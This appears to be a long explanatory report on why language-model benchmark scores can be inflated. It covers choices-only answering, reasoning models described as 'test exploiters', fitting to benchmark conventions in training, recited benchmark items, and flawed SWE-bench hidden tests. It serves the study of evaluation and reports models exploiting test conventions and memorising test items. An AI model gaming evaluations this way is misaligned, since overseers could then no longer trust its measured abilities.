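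The third was that the models worked out the missing question. To test this, the researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. The models scored about as well this way as they did with the ordinary choices-only prompt on ARC and MMLU. The researchers then read 50 cases in which LLaMA-2 had reached the correct answer to an ARC item this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the invented question, but only 42% of those 43 questions meant the same as the original, so LLaMA-2 had not recovered the question in more than half of the 50 cases.

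### What simple classifiers can learn

In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on 19 benchmarks, mostly using word counts similar to those that had exposed SNLI's cues. Within each benchmark, every item had the same possible answers, such as true and false, so the cues had to come from the rest of the item. The study is therefore related to the choices-only test but isn't an example of it.

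The researchers scored the classifiers with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance:

```
kappa = (accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance)
```

On a benchmark with two equally common answers, 60% accuracy gives a kappa of 0.2 and 80% gives 0.6. The best classifier scored a kappa above 0.2 on 9 of the 19 benchmarks and above 0.6 on two, one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial reasoning.

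Pacchiardi and colleagues then looked at results from 44 language models. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the items the classifiers had got right, although the statistical evidence was only moderate. The researchers call this inconclusive because those items may have been easier. The same problem affects comparisons between the Easy and Hard halves of SNLI.

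In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They trained it on each benchmark's training items or half of its test items, then tested it on the remaining items. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%; 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where chance is 10%; and 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options, so chance is 50%.

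Before fine-tuning, the same model had scored 23% on MMLU-Pro with only the options. Most of the 18-point gain probably came from learning what right and wrong options look like in that benchmark, since the training could hardly have taught the model much about the many subjects the benchmark covers. This resembles the recovery Geva and colleagues saw when they moved some of a writer's questions into the training set. One of MMLU-Pro's writers was a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, which generated extra wrong options.

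Cues can also survive an attempt to remove them. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag, selected partly to be harder to answer from the options alone. Prompted models do worse on it than on HellaSwag, but the fine-tuned classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

### Reasoning before or after seeing the options

Many recent models are reasoning models, trained to write out their working before they answer. This gives them more opportunity to compare options, and more opportunity to solve the problem. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tried to separate the two by changing when a model saw the options. They ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and economics, with five ways of presenting an item:

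| What the model sees | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Options only | Reasons, then picks an option |
| Question and options together | Reasons, then picks an option |
| Question only | Reasons, then writes its own answer |
| Question first, options afterwards | Reasons about the question, then picks an option without further reasoning |
| "None of the above" in place of one option | Picks an option, with the right answer sometimes missing |

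In the fourth condition, the researchers could not keep most reasoning models from reasoning again once the models saw the options. They could turn reasoning off for that step in the Qwen3 models, so those models give the cleanest comparison.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they wrote their own answers, and the difference was larger still for reasoning models. Some of that is luck, since a model that doesn't know the answer can still guess. Raman and colleagues subtract the expected value of guessing. For questions with *k* options, their measure of exploitation amounts to

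```
exploitation = score with options − [ free-text score + (1 − free-text score) / k ]
```

Suppose a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly in free text. Guessing at random on the rest would bring it to 70%. If it scores 90% when it sees the options, the exploitation is the 20-point difference. Exploitation was positive for nearly every model and generally highest for reasoning models.

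Multiple-choice scores predicted free-text performance well when the models did all their reasoning before seeing the options. When they could reason after seeing them, the larger models did much better than their free-text scores would suggest. So the options helped mainly because the models could reason about them.

"Exploitation" is a loaded name for this, because some of the extra points take skill. A model that can't solve an equation may be able to substitute each option into it and see which one works, which takes algebra, though less than solving the equation. Free-text marking also counted an answer as wrong if the model gave more digits than it had calculated correctly, whereas a multiple-choice test would let it choose the nearest option. But picking the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without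 them.

The "none of the above" condition gives a clearer sign of test-taking habits. With four options, "none of the above" was the correct answer 25% of the time. When reasoning models saw the options but no question, they chose it 56% of the time, compared with 30% for the other models. In their written reasoning, the reasoning models often treated the item as a trick question, to which "none of the above" would be a common answer. This assumption about how people write tests was wrong in this case.

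Raman and colleagues also compared choices-only scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, using a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect score. Most models scored lower on MMLU-Pro, so its extra options made guessing harder for them. On the same scale, however, the classifier that Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned scores 0.19 on MMLU and 0.34 on MMLU-Pro. The extra options seem to contain more cues, but a model needs training on the benchmark to find many of them.

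### What reasoning models write when the question is missing

Raman and colleagues found that every reasoning model beat every other model on options alone, but the models differed in other ways too, so reasoning may not have been the cause. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested each of 12 models twice, once answering directly and once after reasoning. They used 1,000 questions from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models had the question, and in 15 when they had only the options. The highest choices-only score that the researchers single out is GPT-5's 55.7% on ARC.

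For six of the models they give exact choices-only scores on the two easier benchmarks, where chance is about 25%:

| | ARC, no reasoning | ARC, reasoning | MMLU, no reasoning | MMLU, reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4% | 52.9% | 42.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1% | 51.8% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
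| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3% | 44.4% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| Command R | 45.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 40.4% |

The models scored far above chance without reasoning, and reasoning changed their scores by −1.2 to +6.6 points. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer raised its score only slightly. None of the prompts contained solved examples, so the models did not need to see a benchmark's other items to score this well.

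The researchers then read 180 reasoning traces (the working that a model writes before its answer) from three models on ARC and found five strategies. The models recalled facts about the options, eliminated false options, pointed out patterns among the options, guessed the missing question, or used a shallow cue, as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Traces with shallow cues were more likely to end in a wrong answer on ARC, but not on MMLU.

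When a model guessed the question and picked the correct option, its question matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it picked a wrong option, the figures were 9% and 13%. The gap suggests that recovering the question led to the right answer, but a model could also have picked an option because of a cue and then written a question to suit it. If that option was correct, the question would often resemble the original. The earlier experiment with LLaMA-2 avoids part of this problem because the model had to write its question before answering, and its questions matched 42% of the time. The models may also have seen the questions in training, although none of the guesses matched an original word for word.

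Balepur and colleagues checked whether the traces were consistent with the models' behaviour. GPT-5 correctly identified the option a model had picked from its trace more than 90% of the time. When the researchers planted something odd in the options, such as a duplicate of the correct answer, the models always either mentioned it or changed their answer. These checks make the traces useful evidence, but a trace can agree with an answer without being the reason for it, and the researchers call the traces "soft evidence".

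In one case, the researchers tested the model's reasoning by changing an option. The question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine, explaining in its trace that it was the only one that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which would also be correct, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle.

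### Shallow cues or knowledge

Chandak and colleagues blame the multiple-choice format when a model succeeds without seeing the question. In their view, the format lets a model separate right options from wrong ones when it is supposed to produce an answer, and any score above chance casts doubt on what the benchmark measures. *Test-Time Reasoners* disputes this, arguing that a model uses knowledge the benchmark was meant to test when it recognises a false statement about spiders or works out that four options must belong to a question about recycling.

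Both sides have good evidence, partly because they have studied different things. Fine-tuning a model on a benchmark shows how much it could learn from the form of the options, but not whether ordinary models use all those cues. Reading the traces of a model without that training gives some idea of what it does by default, but a model trained heavily on similar questions might use the cues even if this one doesn't.

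*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents software for checking benchmarks that reports a shortcut only if models pick the correct option without seeing the question and the question they infer does not match the real one. In the paper's example, the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model has used a shortcut if it picks the can because it is the only drink, but not if it works out that the question is about recycling. GPT-5 judged whether the inferred and real questions matched, and it agreed with a human annotator on 82% of a test sample.

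The rule is sensible but doesn't fully separate habit from skill. A model that knows enough science to reject three false options, but never works out the question, would count as using a shortcut. Inferring the question, on the other hand, takes some familiarity with what examiners like to ask, as well as knowledge of the subject. That familiarity is of little use to most users, who don't supply a list of options that includes one correct answer. Raman and colleagues cite a study of conversations shared by ChatGPT users in which only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple-choice questions. So even when a model uses real knowledge to answer without the question, its score can overstate how well it would do on users' tasks.

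### What happens when the question is there

Neither reading establishes what a model does on the ordinary test. A model given only the options has to use whatever clues they contain, but it may not need those clues when it is also given the question.

One way to test whether a model relies on cues in the options is to keep the options and change the question so that a different option becomes correct. If the invented item at the start of this section asked what happens to the boiling point of water as you climb a mountain, the answer would be B. If it asked about a pressure cooker, the answer would be A. All the cues would still point to B, so a model that relied on them would get the second version wrong.

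Srikanth and Rudinger did something similar with language inference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022). They took items that a partial-input model had labelled correctly and edited the part hidden from that model so that the correct label changed. Models given the whole item could adjust their answers to match, even though they had been trained on data full of cues. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues covered more tasks and benchmarks in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) and got more mixed results. Some models still relied on part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

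In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) searched six commonsense benchmarks for pairs of questions that could share the same two options but had different answers. One pair might have "the sun" and "the rain" as options, with the sun correct for one question and the rain for the other. A model that ignored the questions could do no better than 50% on these 820 items. Twelve models ranked in almost the same order on them as on the original benchmarks (Kendall's tau was about 0.9, where 1 means an identical order).

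This is good evidence that none of the twelve models ranked where it did mainly because of cues in the answer options. It is weaker evidence of how many points those cues added, because the order wouldn't change if every model gained about the same amount from them. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, before reasoning models were common.

A model could also use cues only when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose it knows the answers to 80% of a set of four-option questions and scores 45% when it sees only the options. If cues work equally well on the questions it can't answer, they give it 9 of the remaining 20 points, for a total of 89%. Random guessing would give it 5 of those points, for a total of 85%. The cues therefore add only 4 points to its benchmark score, even though its choices-only score is 20 points above chance.

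The cues matter more on harder benchmarks. If the same model knew only 20% of the answers, the cues would add 16 points. Without reasoning, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored about as well on SuperGPQA with the options alone as with the questions included, so cues could account for most of those scores. Similar totals don't prove this, since a model may get different items right in the two conditions. When the models reasoned first, including the questions made a clear difference.

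## How current training methods fit models to benchmark conventions

BERT picked up the habits of particular question writers because researchers trained it on those writers' questions. Developers rarely prepare a general model for one benchmark like this, but the model can still come to fit a benchmark's conventions. The general text it first learns from may include material in the same format. The developer may then train it on similar tasks, reward it for solving tasks built like the benchmark's, or use benchmark scores to decide which version to keep. Most companies don't disclose their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer what happened from the models' behavior.

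### Benchmark-like text in pretraining

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The collection includes quizzes, exam papers and bug reports, and predicting them well requires learning their usual patterns. For example, a letter usually follows a question and four lettered options, and the answer to a school problem about buying apples is usually a small whole number.

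A model can learn a benchmark's conventions without seeing any of its items. Developers commonly remove training text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark. *BAITBENCH* reviews research finding that paraphrased items and datasets derived from a benchmark can get past these filters. The filters aren't designed to remove text that only shares a benchmark's format.

Some developers add such text deliberately. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) gives examples from developers' technical reports. The makers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo mixed requests paired with responses into their pretraining text, and the makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. These reports do not show how many points this adds to a score. When a model's training data are secret, outsiders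 can only guess how much such text they contain.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training, including fine-tuning on similar questions. They don't consider it cheating, because the training data doesn't include the test items themselves. But it can make one model look more capable than another when the only difference is that its developer trained it more on similar tasks.

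They couldn't inspect the training data, so they gave every model the same practice and checked whether the differences remained. They tested 56 base models, which are models that have been through pretraining only, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They compared models from before and after November 2023, roughly when technical reports began to mention these practices. The benchmarks were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the researchers fitted this formula to the scores:

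```
accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N
```

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the amount of pretraining computation, and c is the value of log C below which models do no better than guessing. Above that value, accuracy rises at rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead over older ones that used the same amount of computation. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

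The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, as one would expect if the newer ones had already trained on similar material. The researchers also created a lead among the older models by fine-tuning copies of them. The copies beat the originals by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and the lead vanished once both groups had been fine-tuned.

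The GSM8K result doesn't separate conventions from skill, because 600,000 maths problems can teach a model some maths. Newer models that had learned more maths in pretraining would show the same pattern.

MMLU gives clearer evidence, because the researchers could change the format and keep the questions. Evaluators usually score ARC and HellaSwag by completion, checking which option the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question, without listing the options in the prompt. Newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark when scored this way. When the researchers listed the options with letters, as in MMLU, newer models led by about 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. When they scored MMLU by completion, the newer models' lead disappeared. So newer models seem to have led on MMLU mainly because they were better at answering lettered questions, not because they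 had more knowledge. Leaked MMLU items are an unlikely explanation, since the same lead appeared on the other two benchmarks when the format changed.

A model can also score below its ability because a format is unfamiliar. The Pythia models, whose training text probably contained little in this format, scored no better than chance on MMLU, while the Qwen 1.5 models did well. After the same fine-tuning, models from the two families that had been trained with similar amounts of computation scored about the same.

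Lettered options are a convention of multiple-choice tests in general, so this study tells us little about whether models learn the habits of particular authors. The results were similar for 36 models that had been further trained as assistants, but all the models in the study predate today's reasoning models.

The researchers would rather equalise this kind of practice than ban it, since nobody can reliably detect it. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't prohibit altitude training, and other athletes took it up. Outsiders can equalise models this way only if the developers let them fine-tune the models.

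### Reinforcement learning in benchmark-like environments

Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning give a model text to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A training environment for coding usually has the same parts as a SWE-bench item: a copy of a project, a written request and tests. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) presents a system for training coding agents this way and uses SWE-bench as its main testbed.

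This kind of training can teach a model grading habits. One common method has the model try each task several times and compares every attempt with the average:

```
advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for all attempts at the task
```

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose the task is to stop a program from crashing on empty input, with no instruction about what the program should do instead. The model makes eight attempts, all of which stop the crash. Four return an empty list and four show a clear error message. The tests accept only the empty list, so the first four get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The average is 0.5, so the empty-list attempts have a positive advantage and training makes them more likely, although all eight were equally competent.

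One such task would teach the model little about other tasks. But if the people who built the environments preferred empty lists in thousands of tasks, the model could learn to return them by default. It would then gain points on any benchmark whose authors had the same preference.

Environments in this format are plentiful. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) lists SWE-Gym, with 2,438 tasks from 11 projects, and SWE-smith, with 50,000 synthetic tasks from 128 projects. *Every Benchmark is Broken*, a blog post by jonathanpgabor, argues that training environments closely resemble benchmarks. It quotes the makers of Terminal-Bench 2, who reported that several AI labs and data vendors had called its tasks some of the best environments they had seen. This suggests that labs judge benchmark tasks and training environments by similar standards, but it is not evidence that any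 lab trained on those tasks or copied them.

Checks for leaked items don't rule out shared conventions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared the written instructions of 1,535 training tasks with those of 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, to find exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. The comparison left out reference answers and private scoring criteria, so it could detect a reworded benchmark task but not a preference for empty lists that the training tasks and a benchmark share.

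There is some evidence that scores depend on the details of familiar tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two models on 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE and on MaxxBench's versions of the same tasks, each with changed requirements or starting code. Some changes were as small as asking for lowercase filenames. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

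The developers' tuning of the models to the benchmark could explain these drops. But the changed tasks may also be harder, and there is no comparison with engineers or with a model known to have had no such training. Even if tuning caused the drops, the models could have either memorised particular tasks or learned their general conventions.

This kind of training may raise scores even on a secret benchmark. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research organisation Epoch AI, discussed on its podcast how one might detect general ability by checking whether a model improves on two very different hidden benchmarks at once. He noted that a lab might happen to have bought a training environment much like one of them, because entirely original tasks are hard to think of. He was speculating and gave no example of this happening.

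### Choosing versions by benchmark score

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the makers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their pretraining mixtures after extensive benchmark tests. If a mixture with more quiz-like text scores higher, the developer may choose it without knowing why it did better.

Choosing the version of a model with the highest score can produce a sizeable gain even when all the versions are equally skilled. Suppose a team has twenty equally skilled versions that follow the benchmark's conventions to different degrees, so that their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of the twenty will score nearly 4 points above the mean. Outsiders seldom learn how many versions a developer tried, so the size of this gain in practice is unknown.

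Teams have strong incentives to fit their models to a benchmark's conventions. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) studied the public leaderboards for SWE-bench. By September 2025, the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks, had 133 entries, 74 of them from companies. The entries used only 59 distinct approaches, because teams often submitted the same approach with different language models. These counts cover only the results that teams chose to publish, and they do not show that any team gained points by selecting for the benchmark authors' habits.

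### New maths problems in the old style

Researchers can write new test items to check for inflated scores without knowing how a model was trained. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K by hiring people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems, without help from language models.

They took care to make the new problems as difficult as the originals, with about as many steps and answers of about the same size. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 of the old problems or 4.36 of the new ones. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

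The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Models in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on them at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the affected models had learned some maths. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

Leaked items seem to explain part of the drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K, a sign that they may have seen it, tended to drop further, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but gave the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had used reinforcement learning with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang, Da and colleagues suspect that this scoring passed on information about the right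 reasoning. The researchers also suggest that other developers may have collected training data similar to the benchmark or chosen model versions by their benchmark scores. They did not test these explanations.

GSM1k has limited use for detecting author habits. Its writers saw three GSM8K problems as samples and imitated them so well that people could hardly tell the two sets apart. They also kept to problems with positive whole-number answers. A model that has learned these conventions benefits on both sets, so comparing its scores can't show how much they help. The comparison can detect leaked items and any habits of the original writers that the new ones failed to copy. The leading models' good results are therefore strong evidence that they had not just memorised GSM8K, but weak evidence that they would do as well on a parent's hastily worded problem.

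### Recognising a test

The probability a model gives to a benchmark's text is one measure of whether it recognises the text. Zhang, Da and colleagues calculated it as an average per character:

```
familiarity = (1 / number of characters) × sum of log(probability of each successive token)
```

Familiarity with a benchmark doesn't always come with an inflated score. The Llemma models, whose developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, gave the benchmark's text a high probability but did about as well on the new problems as on GSM8K. Of all the models tested, Mixtral-8x22b gave the text the lowest probability and its instruction-tuned version gave it the highest, yet their scores dropped by similar amounts on the new problems.

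*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that some models can reproduce benchmarks from memory. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80.1% of GSM8K's test problems with their answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9.1% of HumanEval and 0.8% of those GSM8K problems and answers.

When the researchers marked every recited item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmark entries fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and its HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.66. The adjustment helps identify suspect scores, but it doesn't measure how many points the model gained by reciting. It treats every item the model could recite as one it could not have solved, but a capable model could solve most HumanEval problems without having seen them.

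A model can also recognise the style of a test it has never seen. Some reasoning models wrote that an item was probably a trick question when they were given only its answer options. To gain points from this, a model must also have learned something useful about how such tests are marked, and use it when answering.

Recognizing a benchmark can even lower a model's score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites a report by Schaeffer and Räuker in which Kimi K3.1 kept applying a rule from Terminal-Bench's hidden tests after the researchers had edited the task to contradict it. Researchers could test directly whether recognition helps by giving a model the same tasks with and without the signs that they come from a benchmark.

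### New bug reports from old and new projects

SWE-bench draws its tasks from 12 Python projects. Zhang, He and colleagues built SWE-bench-Live from 1,319 newer issues (bug reports and feature requests) posted in 93 projects between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the communities that wrote these issues therefore had no reports in the original benchmark.

The best result came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet working through OpenHands, a program that lets a model read files and run commands. The pair resolved 19.25% of the new issues, compared with 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified under the same settings. This gap is a poor measure of how far the pair had been fitted to SWE-bench, because people had screened SWE-bench Verified to remove tasks that seemed too hard or unsolvable, while SWE-bench-Live was built automatically.

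A comparison within SWE-bench-Live avoids that problem:

| | Projects also in SWE-bench | Other projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projects | 8 | 85 |
| New issues | 216 | 1,103 |
| Average Python files | 744 | 383 |
| Average lines of code | 223,000 | 68,000 |
| Resolution rate | 22.96% | 18.89% |

The pair did better on the projects from SWE-bench, although those projects were larger and the agent generally did worse on large projects. Zhang, He and colleagues take this as evidence that agents have been fitted to those projects, perhaps unintentionally. But the 4-point difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. Also, 210 of the 216 issues come from four projects (Matplotlib, Pylint, Sphinx and xarray), so one unusually easy project could account for much of the difference.

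If the difference is real, the model may have memorised the fixes. It should then do better on older issues, whose fixes were more likely to be in its training data. The researchers found no clear trend by date, even though the issues run until April 2025 and their version of Claude dates from February, so the set includes later issues than the model.

However, comparing results by date doesn't always reveal memorisation. *Test of Time* (2025) found that when a language model wrote the questions, models did no worse on papers from after their training data ended. On fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the same papers' abstracts, most results did get worse. SWE-bench-Live keeps the original wording of its issues, so memorisation should be easier to detect there. But the researchers looked at the trend over all 93 projects, and the eight from SWE-bench supply only about a sixth of the issues,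 so memorised fixes could still have helped on those eight.

The model may instead know the projects well. Matplotlib is a popular library for drawing charts, and a model has probably read its documentation and years of discussion about it. Knowing where Matplotlib handles axis labels is a real skill for someone who works on Matplotlib, though it won't help with a company's private code. Results on a well-known project outside SWE-bench could test this explanation. SWE-bench-Live has 48 issues from Keras, a machine-learning library almost the same size as Matplotlib. If general familiarity explains the difference, the agent should do about as well on Keras as on Matplotlib, provided the fixes are similar in size.

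The agent resolved 48% of issues whose accepted fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fix touched three or more files. The comparison between old and new projects doesn't adjust for fix size, so the agent may have done better on long-established projects simply because they needed smaller fixes.

The remaining explanation is that the model has learned how people in these projects write issues and what their maintainers accept as a fix. It may have learned, for example, that a project's maintainers usually want a warning before they remove an old feature, even when the issue doesn't mention one. Conventions could explain the difference only if they are specific to the eight projects. Zhang, He and colleagues selected the issues in both groups the same way, collecting them with SWE-bench's own script and keeping only those whose accepted change also altered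 the project's tests, so any habits that come from this selection would help on both.

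## When hidden tests reward guessing what the author wanted

Every SWE-bench item starts from a fix that a project's developers had already accepted, and its hidden tests come from that fix. The developers wrote the tests to confirm that this one fix worked, and had no reason to allow for every other fix that would have worked. A model can therefore solve the reported problem and still fail because it made different choices.

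### From pull request to benchmark item

On GitHub, developers propose changes to a project by submitting pull requests, which the maintainers can merge or reject. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran each remaining pull request's tests before and after applying the rest of its changes, and kept it only if at least one test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 benchmark items.

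The model receives the issue text, which averages 195 words, but not the pull request or its discussion. Two groups of hidden tests then run on its edited code. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the accepted fix and passed after it. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the fix, and they check that other features haven't broken. The item counts as resolved only if both groups pass.

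A test can fail on the old code without detecting any bug, only because it calls a function that the fix introduced. *SWE-Factory* (2025) calls this pattern "error2pass" and advises against using such items, since they can make models look less capable than they are. Jimenez and colleagues dropped items that caused installation or runtime errors, but at least one error2pass item still reached SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked set of 500 items.

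### A function name the issue never mentioned

That item is pylint-4551, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) uses as an example. Pylint checks Python code for mistakes, and it comes with a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are labels in Python code for the kind of value a variable should hold. The user gave this example:

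```
class C(object):
    def __init__(self, a: str = None):
        self.a = a
```

Here `str` marks `a` as a string, and the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. One of the hidden test files contains this line:

```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The accepted fix introduced a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention. Suppose an engineer instead adds a few lines to the code that already works out each attribute's type, so that it reads the type hint when there is one. The diagram now shows the type, as the user wanted. But the test file imports `get_annotation`, which doesn't exist in the engineer's version, so none of the tests in that file run and the engineer gets the same mark as someone who changed nothing.

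An engineer might have to guess what a function takes and returns, as well as its name. For example, Debian's *test_utils.py*, a later version of one of pylint's test files, has tests that call `get_annotation` directly and compare the name of what it returns with an expected label.

### Messages, values and extra repairs

Hidden tests can require details besides function names. The scikit-learn item below comes from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the SymPy item from OpenAI's 2026 audit, and the two Django items from Aggarwal and Hu's *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026).

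| Item | Problem in the issue | What the hidden tests also require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| scikit-learn-14520 | A function ignores its `copy` setting | A warning with one exact wording, including the version that will drop the setting |
| django-16667 | A date field crashes on a very large year, month or day | The exact value `0-0-0` for such a date |
| sympy-18199 | A function that solves equations in modular arithmetic misses the root zero | Fixes for two other issues with the same function |
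| django-13794 | A template filter fails to join ordinary text to "lazy" text, which Django produces only when needed | Adding two lazy numbers outside the filter |

OpenAI calls tests too narrow when they enforce one way of writing the fix and too wide when they check for features that the description doesn't mention. The SymPy tests are too wide because the developers fixed three issues in one pull request, and the benchmark shows the model only one of them. The scikit-learn developers settled the wording of their warning in the pull request's discussion, which the model can't read.

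Some tests even penalise good practice. Django's date field already returned the user's input for other invalid dates. An engineer who did the same for very large numbers would fix the crash but fail the test.

### The review behind SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI tried to remove items like these in 2024, working with SWE-bench's creators and 93 Python developers. They drew 1,699 items at random, and three developers independently rated each one on whether the issue was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid fixes. An item was removed if any of the three reported a serious problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of the items for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests, and 68.3% were removed, including some with other faults. From the rest, OpenAI took as many of the longest tasks as it could and filled the remaining places in the 500 at random.

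OpenAI acknowledges that this rule probably removed some sound items. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set and 16% on the original SWE-bench. The new set contained more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so unfair items had made the models look less capable than they were.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the items, OpenAI picked the 138 items that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

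They found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 items (59.4%). The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the items and too wide in 18.8%, and another 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited sample, which was made up of items that a model often failed. Unfair tests make models fail, so such a sample will contain a higher share of them than the whole benchmark. The 82 items are about 16% of the full 500, which is already more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated for the whole set, and the audit didn't cover the 362 items outside the sample.

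OpenAI also had an interest in finding that the remaining failures weren't the models' fault, because its own models compete on the benchmark it was auditing. Aggarwal and Hu provide a partial check. They gave two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, the issue and tests for each item, and flagged the item if both models judged that some reasonable fix would fail the tests. This flagged 117 of the 500 items, or 23%. Among items that earlier reviewers had rated, the method flagged 89% of those rated unfair and 4% of those rated fair. But many of those ratings came from OpenAI's 2024 review, so the check isn't fully independent.

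The February audit also tested whether models remembered the accepted fixes. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each item for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce a fix or exact details of the issue for some items. Gemini, given only an item's ID, wrote out the issue and the fix with the correct line numbers. OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so the audit doesn't show how common this was.

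In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed each issue to a model a piece at a time, without the code, and looked in its answers for details that it could not have got from the prompt. Every model they tested recalled parts of the fix or the tests for more than 18% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the audit of July 2026

In February, OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. Its creators had tried to prevent underspecification by adding written requirements and descriptions of any new functions to each issue. The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

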